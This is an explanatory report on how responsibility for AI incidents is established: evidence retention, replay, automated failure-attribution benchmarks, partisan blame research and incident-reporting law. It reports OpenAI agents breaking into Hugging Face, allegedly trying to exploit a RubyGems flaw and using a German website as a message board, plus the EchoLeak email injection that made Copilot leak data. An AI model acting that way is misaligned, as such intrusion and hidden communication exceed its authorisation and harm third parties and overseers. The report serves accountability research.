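The confidence ratings are judgments about a hypothetical investigation, not measurements. Methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce, so even the provider's finding is not proof.

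The provider in this story finds evidence against itself and shares it, but a real provider would have good reason to stop looking sooner. The firm's own tests clear it. A regulator who received only the firm's report would learn that the checks had worked but would have no way to test whether the model was to blame.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also tell investigators to consider "benign but harmful" behaviour, in which a model working as it was trained to produces a harmful output without any attack. Suppose that a developer trains an assistant to be agreeable, and it encourages a client to put their life savings into one company. An investigator looking for poisoned data, an intruder or a bug would find nothing. The developer could truthfully announce that it had found no malfunction, and many people would take this to mean that the AI was not to blame. But this is still a model fault, because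 the harm came from how the developer trained the assistant. There may also be a deployment fault if the firm that deployed the assistant should never have given it that job.

### Records that disappear

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the kinds of evidence by how quickly they vanish. The contents of the chips' memory may last less than one request. The full text that the model received is usually lost unless somebody logged it. Logs and document stores last longer but can change, while the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the training data last longest. Those durable records are often the best evidence of why a system misbehaved, but they are the hardest for the injured party to get access to.

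Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, retrieved documents or configuration behind a particular result. A deploying organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision may therefore be unable to do so.

Retention periods create another gap. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. About two months passed between the AWS outage and the first newspaper report of it, so logs kept for only 30 days would have been deleted before the public argument began.

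A rule that keeps flagged conversations longer preserves evidence of user misuse well after evidence of unflagged model faults is gone. Companies may not have intended this, but an investigator who arrives after six months will find records skewed toward user misuse.

Logs contain medical questions, business secrets and private messages, so keeping everything is not an obvious solution. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports. Companies would store the complete logs for an initial period, extend it if an investigation needs more time, and give investigators access on request. That seems a reasonable compromise, though the public would have to trust the small group with access to the complete logs, and regulators may lack the expertise to analyse what they receive. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which should help with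 logs but will not give investigators access to the model's internals.

Some evidence is not in anyone's records. Trout and colleagues note that an agent may have followed a command on a third party's web page that has since changed or disappeared. If nobody saved the page, an attack and a spontaneous error can look the same.

### What re-running a model can prove

Re-running an incident with one factor changed seems the natural way to apply the but-for test. For EchoLeak, investigators could run Copilot 100 times with the malicious email in the inbox and 100 times without it. If private information leaked in 40 of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it, the email would clearly be a cause.

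A failure to reproduce the harm is much weaker evidence, because a language model can give different outputs to the same input. If a model makes a dangerous error in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 runs is about 37% (0.99^100). An investigator would need roughly 300 clean runs to bring that below 5%. A company that announces it "could not reproduce the problem" after ten tries has shown very little. Reproducing the error proves only that the model can make it, and the original failure may have had another trigger.

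Providers can also update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation, and an outsider usually cannot verify that the version being tested is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. The EU AI Act does not define such a mechanism.

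A saved copy of a task can pass an identity check and still fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated task at 24 points and used digital fingerprints to confirm that the copies were identical. They then continued from each copy, using a fixed script instead of a model so that only the surroundings could vary. Five copies of each saved state always matched one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. When they restored that position, every copy matched the original.

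Investigators would have missed this if they had checked their re-runs only against each other, or looked only at the final result, which was the same every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between the restored run and the original, before they draw causal conclusions. Exact replay may be impossible for models that a company runs on its own servers. If it is, investigators must compare many runs statistically.

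The investigator also has to start the test from a point before the original error to learn what that error caused. If an agent has already deleted some files, correcting its instructions and letting it continue in the damaged system tests a situation that never arose.

### Automated attribution

Reading thousands of steps by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the fault. The early standard was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. A model reads the log of each run and names the agent responsible and the decisive step. Later benchmarks supply fuller records or plant the errors so that the right answer is known.

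| Test | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records plus re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, best result with a 2026 method | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Runs with planted errors, same 2026 method | 85.4% | 80.3% |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 AI agent failures. Adding the inputs and system details to the agents' outputs raised accuracy in identifying the failed step by 76%, while adding the ability to re-run the system raised it by only another 10%. The judge also had the correct answer to the task in these tests, and scores fell without it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When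 failures from the outputs alone. These results are strong evidence that companies should store full inputs.

The 2026 method in the last two rows comes from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces how an error spread. Its best scores are much higher than those from 2025. It can often find where a run went wrong, but it identified the type of error in only 41% of the runs with planted errors.

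Those runs come from *Who&When Pro* (2026), which contains 12,326 failures. Its pipeline replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects one error. Researchers also use injected errors to train models. *AgenTracer* (2026) presents a small model, trained partly on such errors, that beat much larger commercial models by up to 18.18% on Who&When. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro from its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

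However, high scores on planted errors may mean little. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple word classifier that looked at each step in isolation, so it could not check claims against earlier events. It still found the planted error in 95 to 100% of runs from two of the single-agent systems. In one of them, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the error, which revealed where the error was. Models trained on those runs scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, though differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Real incidents involve natural errors, so the Who&When and TraceElephant scores are probably the better guide.

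Experts disagree about the right answers too. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly treats attribution as a task with multiple perspectives. Researchers also define the decisive error differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the failure was still avoidable until then. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, so they blame the agent that invented the fact. In the AWS outage, the first rule could lead to blaming the missing reviewer and the second to blaming Kiro.

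### Audita

The most ambitious attempt to fix these problems is *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for teams of robots and AI agents. Du and Chen object that existing tools rely on logs that anyone might have altered, and look for a single culprit when there may be several or none.

In Audita, every agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system seals them into a record that nobody can change unnoticed. After an accident, the program discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then removes the remaining commands, alone or in combination, and re-runs the events to see whether the harm still occurs. Each cause gets a grade:

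responsibility = 1 / (number of actions changed + number of other facts held fixed)

The program uses the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm. If changing one command is enough, that command gets a grade of 1. If two commands would each have caused the accident alone, both must be changed, and each gets ½. The grades are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1. In the simplified model of the AWS outage, all three factors would get 1, so the formula ranks them no better than the but-for test did.

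Audita therefore adds duties, which the operators register in advance. An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and the breach made a difference. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. So even with perfect records, the verdict depends heavily on who wrote the duties, and in a political dispute people would fight over that next.

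Du and Chen tested Audita on three sets of 480 runs in which language models worked together on maths problems, some with injected faults. The average distance between the reported grades and the true ones was 0.159 for Audita and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. In 300 simulated robot accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, although their instructions allowed the answer "NONE". When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the records, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 attempts, while the signed version was unaffected.

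These results are impressive, but they come from favourable conditions. The "true" grades rest on the same theory of causation that Audita uses, and all the physical accidents are simulated. The guarantees also require models that can be re-run exactly, which excludes many commercial services, and they cover only communication that passes through the record. On ordinary logs from Who&When, with no re-running, a cut-down version named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly less often than the language-model judges did.

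### The accuracy a public finding needs

A developer looking for a bug can use a tool that is right half the time, because checking a wrong suggestion takes only an hour or so. A public finding requires a more reliable tool, because it can end a career or change a law. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the field has no agreed evidentiary standards, so any threshold for reliability is a matter of judgment, but some arithmetic shows how far current tools fall short of a sensible threshold.

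In a hypothetical set of 100 disputed incidents, an AI component was at fault in 50 and the other 50 had unrelated causes. A tool names the right component in 72% of the first 50, which is about the best recent result on Who&When. Like the judges in Du and Chen's test, it always names a component. It would be right in 36 incidents and wrong in 64, including the 50 where no AI component was at fault.

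Suppose an investigating body wants no more than one in 20 published accusations to be wrong. Even a tool that correctly named the component in 45 of the 50 real faults could make only two false accusations across all 100 incidents, and it would have to give no answer in the other 53. The ability to withhold an answer matters at least as much as headline accuracy, but most benchmarks do not reward it.

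The errors would also have to affect all parties equally. If a tool was right 95% of the time but most of its errors were missed deployment faults, it would favour every organisation that deploys AI systems, including governments. Current benchmarks cannot detect such a bias, because they measure whether a tool identifies the agent or step that failed, not whether it correctly assigns responsibility to the developer, the deployer or the user. For now, these tools are most useful for helping human investigators decide where to look first.

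## How party loyalty shapes judgments about cause

Better records make it harder to dispute what an AI system did, but they do less to settle who is responsible, because people who accept the same facts can still disagree about the cause. They often prefer the account that suits their political party, a tendency called partisan sorting. Most of what political scientists know about it comes from studies of hurricanes, recessions and a pandemic, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

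### Blame after Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal, state and local officials blamed each other for the poor response. *Assigning Blame* (2006), from the terrorism research consortium START, describes an experiment that the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo ran in May 2006 with a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults. Respondents ranked seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage. Some respondents saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both.

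People who saw party labels put more blame on officials of the other party. Those who saw job titles made more principled judgments, based on what each official was supposed to do. The hurricane was the same in every version, so the labels must have caused the shift. The study is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is, because there were at least three versions of the question and an average of no more than about 130 people saw each one.

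Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, looked more closely at the job titles. Telling Democrats and Republicans who held which job changed both groups' views about blame in the same direction. The information could easily have driven them further apart, because they disagreed sharply about how to divide power between Washington and the states.

Malhotra and Kuo also tested party labels on 1,015 adults in February 2007. According to START, they asked how responsible three officials, including the heads of the CIA and the FBI, were for leaving the country vulnerable to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The labels again moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers further apart.

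### Accepting the facts and moving the blame

The Katrina experiments changed what people knew about the officials. The Danish political scientist Martin Bisgaard studied what happens when the facts themselves become bad for the party in power.

Bisgaard's first case was the financial crisis in Britain, where Labour was in government. *Perceiving the Unobservable* (Bisgaard, 2016) summarises the study, which used 71 monthly rounds of the British Election Study from 2004 to 2010. Before the run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007, Labour supporters were more positive about the economy than Conservatives were. As the crisis deepened, the two groups converged, and both said the economy had got worse. But on a question about what affected the economy most, which 18,503 people answered, Conservatives became more likely to name the British government, and Labour supporters became less likely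 to.

A survey like this cannot separate the effect of the crisis from the effect of what politicians were saying about it. Bisgaard therefore ran four experiments, one with 1,310 Americans and three with Danish samples of 796, 653 and 499. Participants read good or bad news about the economy, such as a mock newspaper article about growth. Supporters and opponents of the government changed their view of the economy in much the same way but disagreed about who was responsible, even when they answered in their own words and nobody had mentioned the president or the government.

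The American participants also rated arguments about responsibility, including one that President Obama was responsible because a president can easily raise or cut government spending. Democrats thought this a much better argument when the news was good than when it was bad, and Republicans thought the opposite. Bisgaard (2019) reports in *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* that giving people credible arguments about responsibility did little to reduce the split.

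The process has roughly four steps:

1. Something goes wrong, and the evidence is too plain for most people to deny.
2. Supporters and opponents of the government both accept that things are worse.
3. To hold this against the government, a person also has to believe that the government caused it. That belief depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, so it is easier to change than the belief about the facts.
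4. Supporters move the responsibility elsewhere, for instance to the banks or the world economy, and opponents move it towards the government.

Bisgaard calls this a "hydraulic" model because pressure on one belief pushes up another. As an invented example, suppose people's anger at a government equals how bad they think things are, from 0 to 10, multiplied by the share of responsibility they assign to the government. A supporter and an opponent both start with a rating of 4 and a share of 50%, so each has an anger of 2. A crisis then raises both ratings to 8, so the two still agree about how bad things are. If the supporter lowers the government's share to 25% and the opponent raises it to 75%, the supporter's anger stays at 2 while the opponent's triples to 6.

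The dispute over the AWS outage, which was mostly about what to call the cause, had the same structure without the parties.

### Selective attribution during COVID-19

Researchers surveyed about 600 Americans every Sunday from 8 March to 12 April 2020, as partisan disagreement over blame for the pandemic was beginning. In every round, Democrats and Republicans gave similar estimates of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Both groups' ratings of the threat rose by almost a full point on a five-point scale, and both changed their behaviour at about the same time. But Democrats' average rating of how much blame President Trump deserved for the pandemic rose by 0.79 points on a four-point scale, while Republicans' rose by only 0.26. The parties diverged little over how much to blame government agencies, bad luck or nature.

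The researchers then ran three experiments in which people read either good or bad pandemic news that did not mention any politician. The table shows how much good news, compared with bad news, moved the average answer, as a percentage of the full scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Country's performance: Democrats | Country's performance: Republicans | President's responsibility: Democrats | President's responsibility: Republicans |
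| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020, Trump | 1,059 | +17.3 | +16.3 | −7.0 | +6.0 |
| October 2020, Trump | 2,504 | +16.5 | +17.5 | −5.9 | +9.9 |
| December 2021, Biden | 4,484 | +13.8 | +12.8 | +2.7 | −4.0 |

Voters in the two parties reacted almost identically to the news but drew opposite conclusions about the president. The pattern reversed when the president's party changed, which is strong evidence that neither party's voters are simply fairer than the other's.

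The effects on responsibility are modest, however. The gap between the parties' reactions was 13 points in the first experiment, 16 in the second and 7 in the third. These figures probably understate how far apart a long political fight can push people, because a few paragraphs of news have a limited effect on people who have already read about a pandemic for months. The participants also came from a paid online pool, which is more diverse than a student sample but tends to be young.

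### What party leaders add

These experiments show that voters can sort themselves without any help from politicians. Leaders can still make the gap wider or narrower.

Bisgaard's best evidence, from work with Rune Slothuus, is a Danish survey that happened to question the same people before and after the government changed its position on the budget deficit. Until the spring of 2010, the centre-right government did not treat the deficit as a problem. In May it proposed spending cuts and began to describe the deficit as a serious threat. The government's supporters had been less worried about the deficit than the opposition's supporters, but they followed their leaders and the gap disappeared. An experiment with 417 people, run while the other side was in government, produced similar results.

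The Danish study concerned whether a problem existed, while Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues (2008), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied who was blamed for one. After Hurricane Katrina, national politicians persuaded part of the public that the state government was at fault. People who followed the coverage more closely were more likely to accept this account, though how persuasive they found it depended on their existing leanings.

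*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that voters who trust their own side's sources may be trying to get things right, because they assume that people who share their values also have better access to the relevant facts. Few voters can check whether a hospital's AI system was badly configured, so most have to trust somebody. If the health minister blames the supplier's model and the opposition blames the ministry for installing it badly, each voter will probably start with the politician they already trust.

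A leader's first statement after an AI incident could therefore matter a great deal, including for the better. If a minister admits a deployment fault, supporters may accept that explanation more readily than they would from an outside expert. The direction of this effect seems plausible, but nobody can infer its size from a Danish budget debate.

### Cheerleading, prior beliefs and loyalty

Researchers disagree about what these gaps mean. The least alarming explanation is that some respondents are cheerleading, meaning they know the correct answer but give the one that helps their side. John Bullock and colleagues tested this in 2015 by paying people small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics. The payments cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. Paying people to admit they did not know cut it further.

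That result is a reason to be cautious about polls in which voters seem to disagree about basic facts. It is harder to apply to blame, because a researcher can pay participants for giving the correct unemployment rate, but there is no established correct answer to how responsible a president was for a pandemic. In their third experiment, the COVID-19 researchers instead asked some participants to be even-handed and warned them that they would have to justify their answers. The gap in how the parties assigned responsibility was just as large with the warning as without it. So cheerleading probably explains less of the disagreement about cause than of the disagreement about facts, though a warning is a weaker incentive than money. Even insincere answers can influence politicians who read the poll.

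A second explanation is that people reason sensibly from different starting beliefs. Suppose that an AI system in public hospitals performs badly for a year. Two voters both begin by thinking it equally likely that the ministry's decisions or outside factors determined how well the system worked. They also agree that outside factors would produce a bad result half the time. They differ only about the ministry. The government's supporter thinks that its decisions turn out badly 20% of the time, and the opponent thinks 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the ministry was responsible:

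supporter: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%

opponent: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

Both started at 50% and moved in opposite directions after seeing the same bad result, though neither made a mistake in reasoning. After a good year, their numbers would swap. The COVID-19 experiments show this pattern.

The COVID-19 researchers measured people's party loyalty and their opinions of each leader's competence beforehand, so that they could compare the two explanations. Good news raised the responsibility people assigned to Trump by 22 points more among those with the highest opinion of his competence than among those with the lowest. For Biden, the difference was 15 points. After the researchers accounted for competence, the strength and direction of people's party identity had about a fifth as much effect, too little to distinguish from zero. Some of Bisgaard's Danish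 results also fit the competence explanation. Supporters of left-wing parties outside the governing coalition assigned responsibility much as the coalition's own supporters did.

Bisgaard anticipated this objection and thought the argument ratings answered it, since the same argument should not become weaker just because the economy is shrinking. This point is fair but not decisive, because someone with good reason to doubt a conclusion may also sensibly look harder for flaws in an argument for it.

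A 2026 study provides better evidence that loyalty biases judgment. It assigned people to teams at random, so members of different teams had no reason to start with different beliefs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, people still accepted information more readily when it suited their own team. This shows that loyalty can bias people even when their prior beliefs don't differ. It does not show how much of the disagreement about real governments comes from loyalty, and the COVID-19 results suggest that the share may be small. However, loyalty could also have shaped prior beliefs, such as views of a president's competence, long before any experiment.

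One well-known version of the loyalty explanation, that party loyalty sways judgment most among people who are good with numbers, has not held up well. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of figures that was easy to misread. People who were good with numbers did better when the figures were about a skin cream. When the same figures were about gun control, answers depended on people's politics, most of all among those who were good with numbers, a pattern Kahan called "motivated numeracy". But when Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) tested the idea on a large probability sample of Americans, they found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. A body investigating an AI failure should not leave technical evidence out of its report for fear that it might most divide the readers best equipped to understand it.

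If people judge cause mainly to protect their party, evidence about an incident will do little to change their judgment until they have less to lose by accepting it. If they reason mainly from beliefs about competence, a ministry's record with earlier AI systems is relevant evidence, and publishing it could bring the two sides closer.

### Whether AI divides the parties yet

For several years, AI was unusual among political issues in the United States because the parties hardly differed on it. As late as February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) concluded from an Ipsos survey that AI had not become a partisan issue. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties had become equally concerned but differed over regulation. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026)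 reproduces Pew's figures and adds that Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021.

Later polls show a larger gap, with Democrats now more worried. YouGov (2026) asked in May whether AI was developing too fast and repeated the question about three weeks later. In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC also asked about the pace of development, in a poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

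| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | – | 50% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AP-NORC in Fortune, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | – | About 50% |
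| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |

The gap between the parties on the pace of AI was 9 points in early May, 5 points a few weeks later and about 25 points in October. It has probably grown. President Trump had spoken out against slowing down by October, and the Danish research suggests that supporters would follow. But the size of the increase is uncertain, because different pollsters ran these surveys with different samples, and the figure for independents alone moved 10 points in the three weeks between the two YouGov polls.

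The parties also weigh the risks differently. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September poll for Politico in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a race with countries such as China. Majorities in every group favored caution, but Republicans were more willing than Democrats to press ahead.

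Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on the issue, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published in September 2026, however, reported a significant lead for the Democrats. When voters haven't decided which party to trust on an issue, both parties have a strong reason to contest how the public interprets the next incident.

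### From opinions about AI to blame for AI harms

These polls measure concern about AI and support for regulating it. Someone can want AI development to slow down and still blame a hospital's managers for installing an AI system badly. There is little direct evidence on how Democrats and Republicans assign blame after a particular AI failure, so the following expectations are inferences from research on other kinds of events.

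Party loyalty should affect judgments about cause least when a private company runs the system and no politician has defended it, because voters then have no party label to react to. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this pattern, since politicians from both parties wrote letters about the company afterwards.

The effect of party loyalty should be strongest when a government runs the system. A president's supporters would accept that the harm happened but blame the model, its supplier or a user, while opponents would blame the officials who deployed the system. The COVID-19 experiments support this fairly directly, because they tested how people judge a president after a bad outcome. If the other party won the next election and a similar system failed, each group of voters should adopt the explanation the other group gave before.

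Third, people may favor the explanation that supports the policy they want. A finding of model fault strengthens the case for regulating developers, and Annenberg found a 24-point gap between the parties over whether the government had regulated too little. Republicans might therefore prefer to blame user misuse even when no official was involved. This is the least certain of the three expectations, because 53% of Republicans also wanted more regulation, which makes it harder for the party's supporters to unite behind one explanation. That could change if party leaders settled on one. Polish opinion about the 2010 Smolensk air crash shows that disagreement over a cause can persist long after parties take sides.

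Researchers could easily test this directly by describing one harm and varying four details at random: whether the model ignored an instruction, whether the user got around a safeguard, whether the organisation gave the system overly broad permissions, and whether the organisation was a company, a Democratic administration or a Republican one. Participants would then divide 100 points of blame among the developer, the organisation, the user and chance. They would be judging the evidence if only the first three details affected their answers, but judging by party loyalty if Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to the fourth.

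The experiment would need about 2,300 people, not counting those who read about a company, to detect a 7-point difference in how the two parties react to the two administrations. This assumes that individual answers typically vary by about 30 points around the average, that the groups are equal in size, and that the researchers want the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 400 people, they would probably miss the difference and might wrongly report that judgments about AI harms do not differ by party.

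### Whether independent sources narrow the gap

Most proposals for handling disputed incidents assume that people will listen to someone with no stake in the outcome. *When politicians and governments fail, people blame the other party* (Lyons and Jaeger, 2014) tested a version of this assumption. Participants read a made-up article about a state that had failed to balance its budget and had its credit rating cut. The researchers varied which party held the governor's office and the legislature, and whether a spokesperson for a credit-rating agency blamed the participant's own party or the other one.

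Without an expert's judgment, participants blamed a governor of their own party about as much as one from the other party. They accepted an expert spokesperson's judgment when it blamed the other party but ignored it when it blamed their own, so hearing from the expert created a partisan gap in blame.

This result suggests that an independent finding may not produce agreement, but there are other reasons to publish one. If the finding is right and half of the public moves towards it while the other half doesn't change its view, the public as a whole is better informed, even though it is more divided. The evidence is also limited, because the experiment used a fictional state budget and a single expert, and most people may not consider a credit-rating agency a neutral source.

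The speaker's identity sometimes affects how people assign blame. Marvel (2014), in *In the wake of public crises, political "blame games"*, gave 840 American adults made-up statements about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings. In each statement, a member of Congress or a senior public safety manager blamed the FBI, blamed the Boston police or said that no agency was at fault. Democrats found the manager clearly more credible than a member of Congress whose party they did not know, while Republicans saw little difference. When the manager said that no agency was at fault, Democrats rated the FBI's blame about 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale and the police's about 0.6 points lower. Statements blaming the police had no reliable effect on anyone, whoever made them.

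Those numbers are uncertain, because dividing 840 people among 12 statements and a control group leaves about 65 in each, and fewer still from each party. But they suggest that a professional investigator might persuade some voters more than a politician would, while making little difference to others. Voters may also ignore a source from outside domestic politics. In a British experiment about responsibility for policy, voters of every political leaning responded to information from their national government and ignored what EU officials told them. An international body that investigates an AI incident could be ignored in the same way.

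The evidence on findings that both parties endorse is weaker. The Danish study did not test joint statements, but it implies that voters follow their own leaders, so a joint statement by politicians from both sides should narrow the gap. A report by a committee with members from each party might also narrow it if those members defend the report in public, but probably not if they sign it and then describe it differently to their own supporters.

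The most encouraging results still come from the Katrina survey, in which people of both parties judged officials more by their duties when told the officials' job titles. Job titles contain no verdict on blame, so they give loyal supporters nothing obvious to reject. Before giving a verdict on the cause, an account of an AI incident could similarly list who chose the system, who set its permissions and who was supposed to check its output. Leveson's CAST method already produces such a list. This might not work as well in a bitter political dispute as it did in a survey, but it would take little effort to try, and readers who rejected the verdict would at least know who had been responsible for what.

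## Reporting duties that apply before the cause is known

The company that built or runs an AI system usually learns of a problem first, and most reporting laws require it to tell the authorities only if the AI caused the harm. The company therefore decides the disputed question of whether the AI was the cause before anyone else knows about the incident. If it decides that a user was to blame, it can stay silent and believe that it has obeyed the law, and people who never hear of the incident cannot establish who was responsible for what.

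Suppose 100 people are harmed while an AI system is in use. The system clearly caused the harm in 30 cases and clearly had nothing to do with it in another 30, and its role in the other 40 is unclear. A company that resolves every doubt in its own favour reports only the first 30, so the regulator never learns of the 40 unclear cases, which most need an outside investigator.

Companies have used this kind of latitude before. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* recounts what happened when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was vague about which documents on safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that there were defects or that the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same problems NHTSA had identified. Some US states did not require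 companies to disclose a data breach if the data was encrypted, so companies did not disclose breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

The main rules that apply to AI differ most in how much of the causal question they leave to the reporter.

| Rule | What sets off a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
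| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Serious harm with an established or reasonably likely causal link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authority | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A "serious incident", which the Act defines causally | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | In force |
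| California's SB 53 | One of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Starts in January 2027 |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | A crash of a listed kind with the automated system on shortly beforehand | 5 days; monthly for minor crashes | NHTSA | Last major amendment in June 2025 |

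### Europe's causal test

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and a serious incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. This threshold is fairly low, so a provider that is unsure of the cause should report.

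The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains "causal" with a version of the but-for test, which covers harm that would not, or would probably not, have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Under the draft, if an AI system misreads a scan and the doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis, the system has indirectly caused the harm, even though a human made the final decision.

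But the draft excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. Incidents caused by misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen still count, but the provider makes the first judgment about what was foreseeable. User misuse is therefore a possible reason not to report an incident, as well as one of the causes people dispute afterward.

The 15-day deadline has a similar weakness. It runs from when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident, which the Act defines as one that the AI system directly or indirectly led to. A provider that sincerely rejects the link can say that it was never aware of a serious incident, so the 15 days never began. A regulator could later call that view unreasonable, but it would have to learn about the case from another source.

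Article 73 also protects evidence. Until a provider has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's draft gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs as examples. The ban would help preserve records that investigators need. But it applies to the investigation that follows a report, so a provider that sees no need to report may also see no need to leave the system unchanged.

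Most of this does not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 may still formally stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start on the later dates.

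### What OpenAI did and did not report in Europe

The separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models already applies. In 2026, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI says that the agents used it for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw.

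OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its account is right, but it may have if the researchers are right, although the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be. Either way, whether the regulator got a report depended on the company's own view of a disputed event, and the public learned of the event from outsiders. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI didn't report an incident in which its agents used a German website as a makeshift message board, and suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

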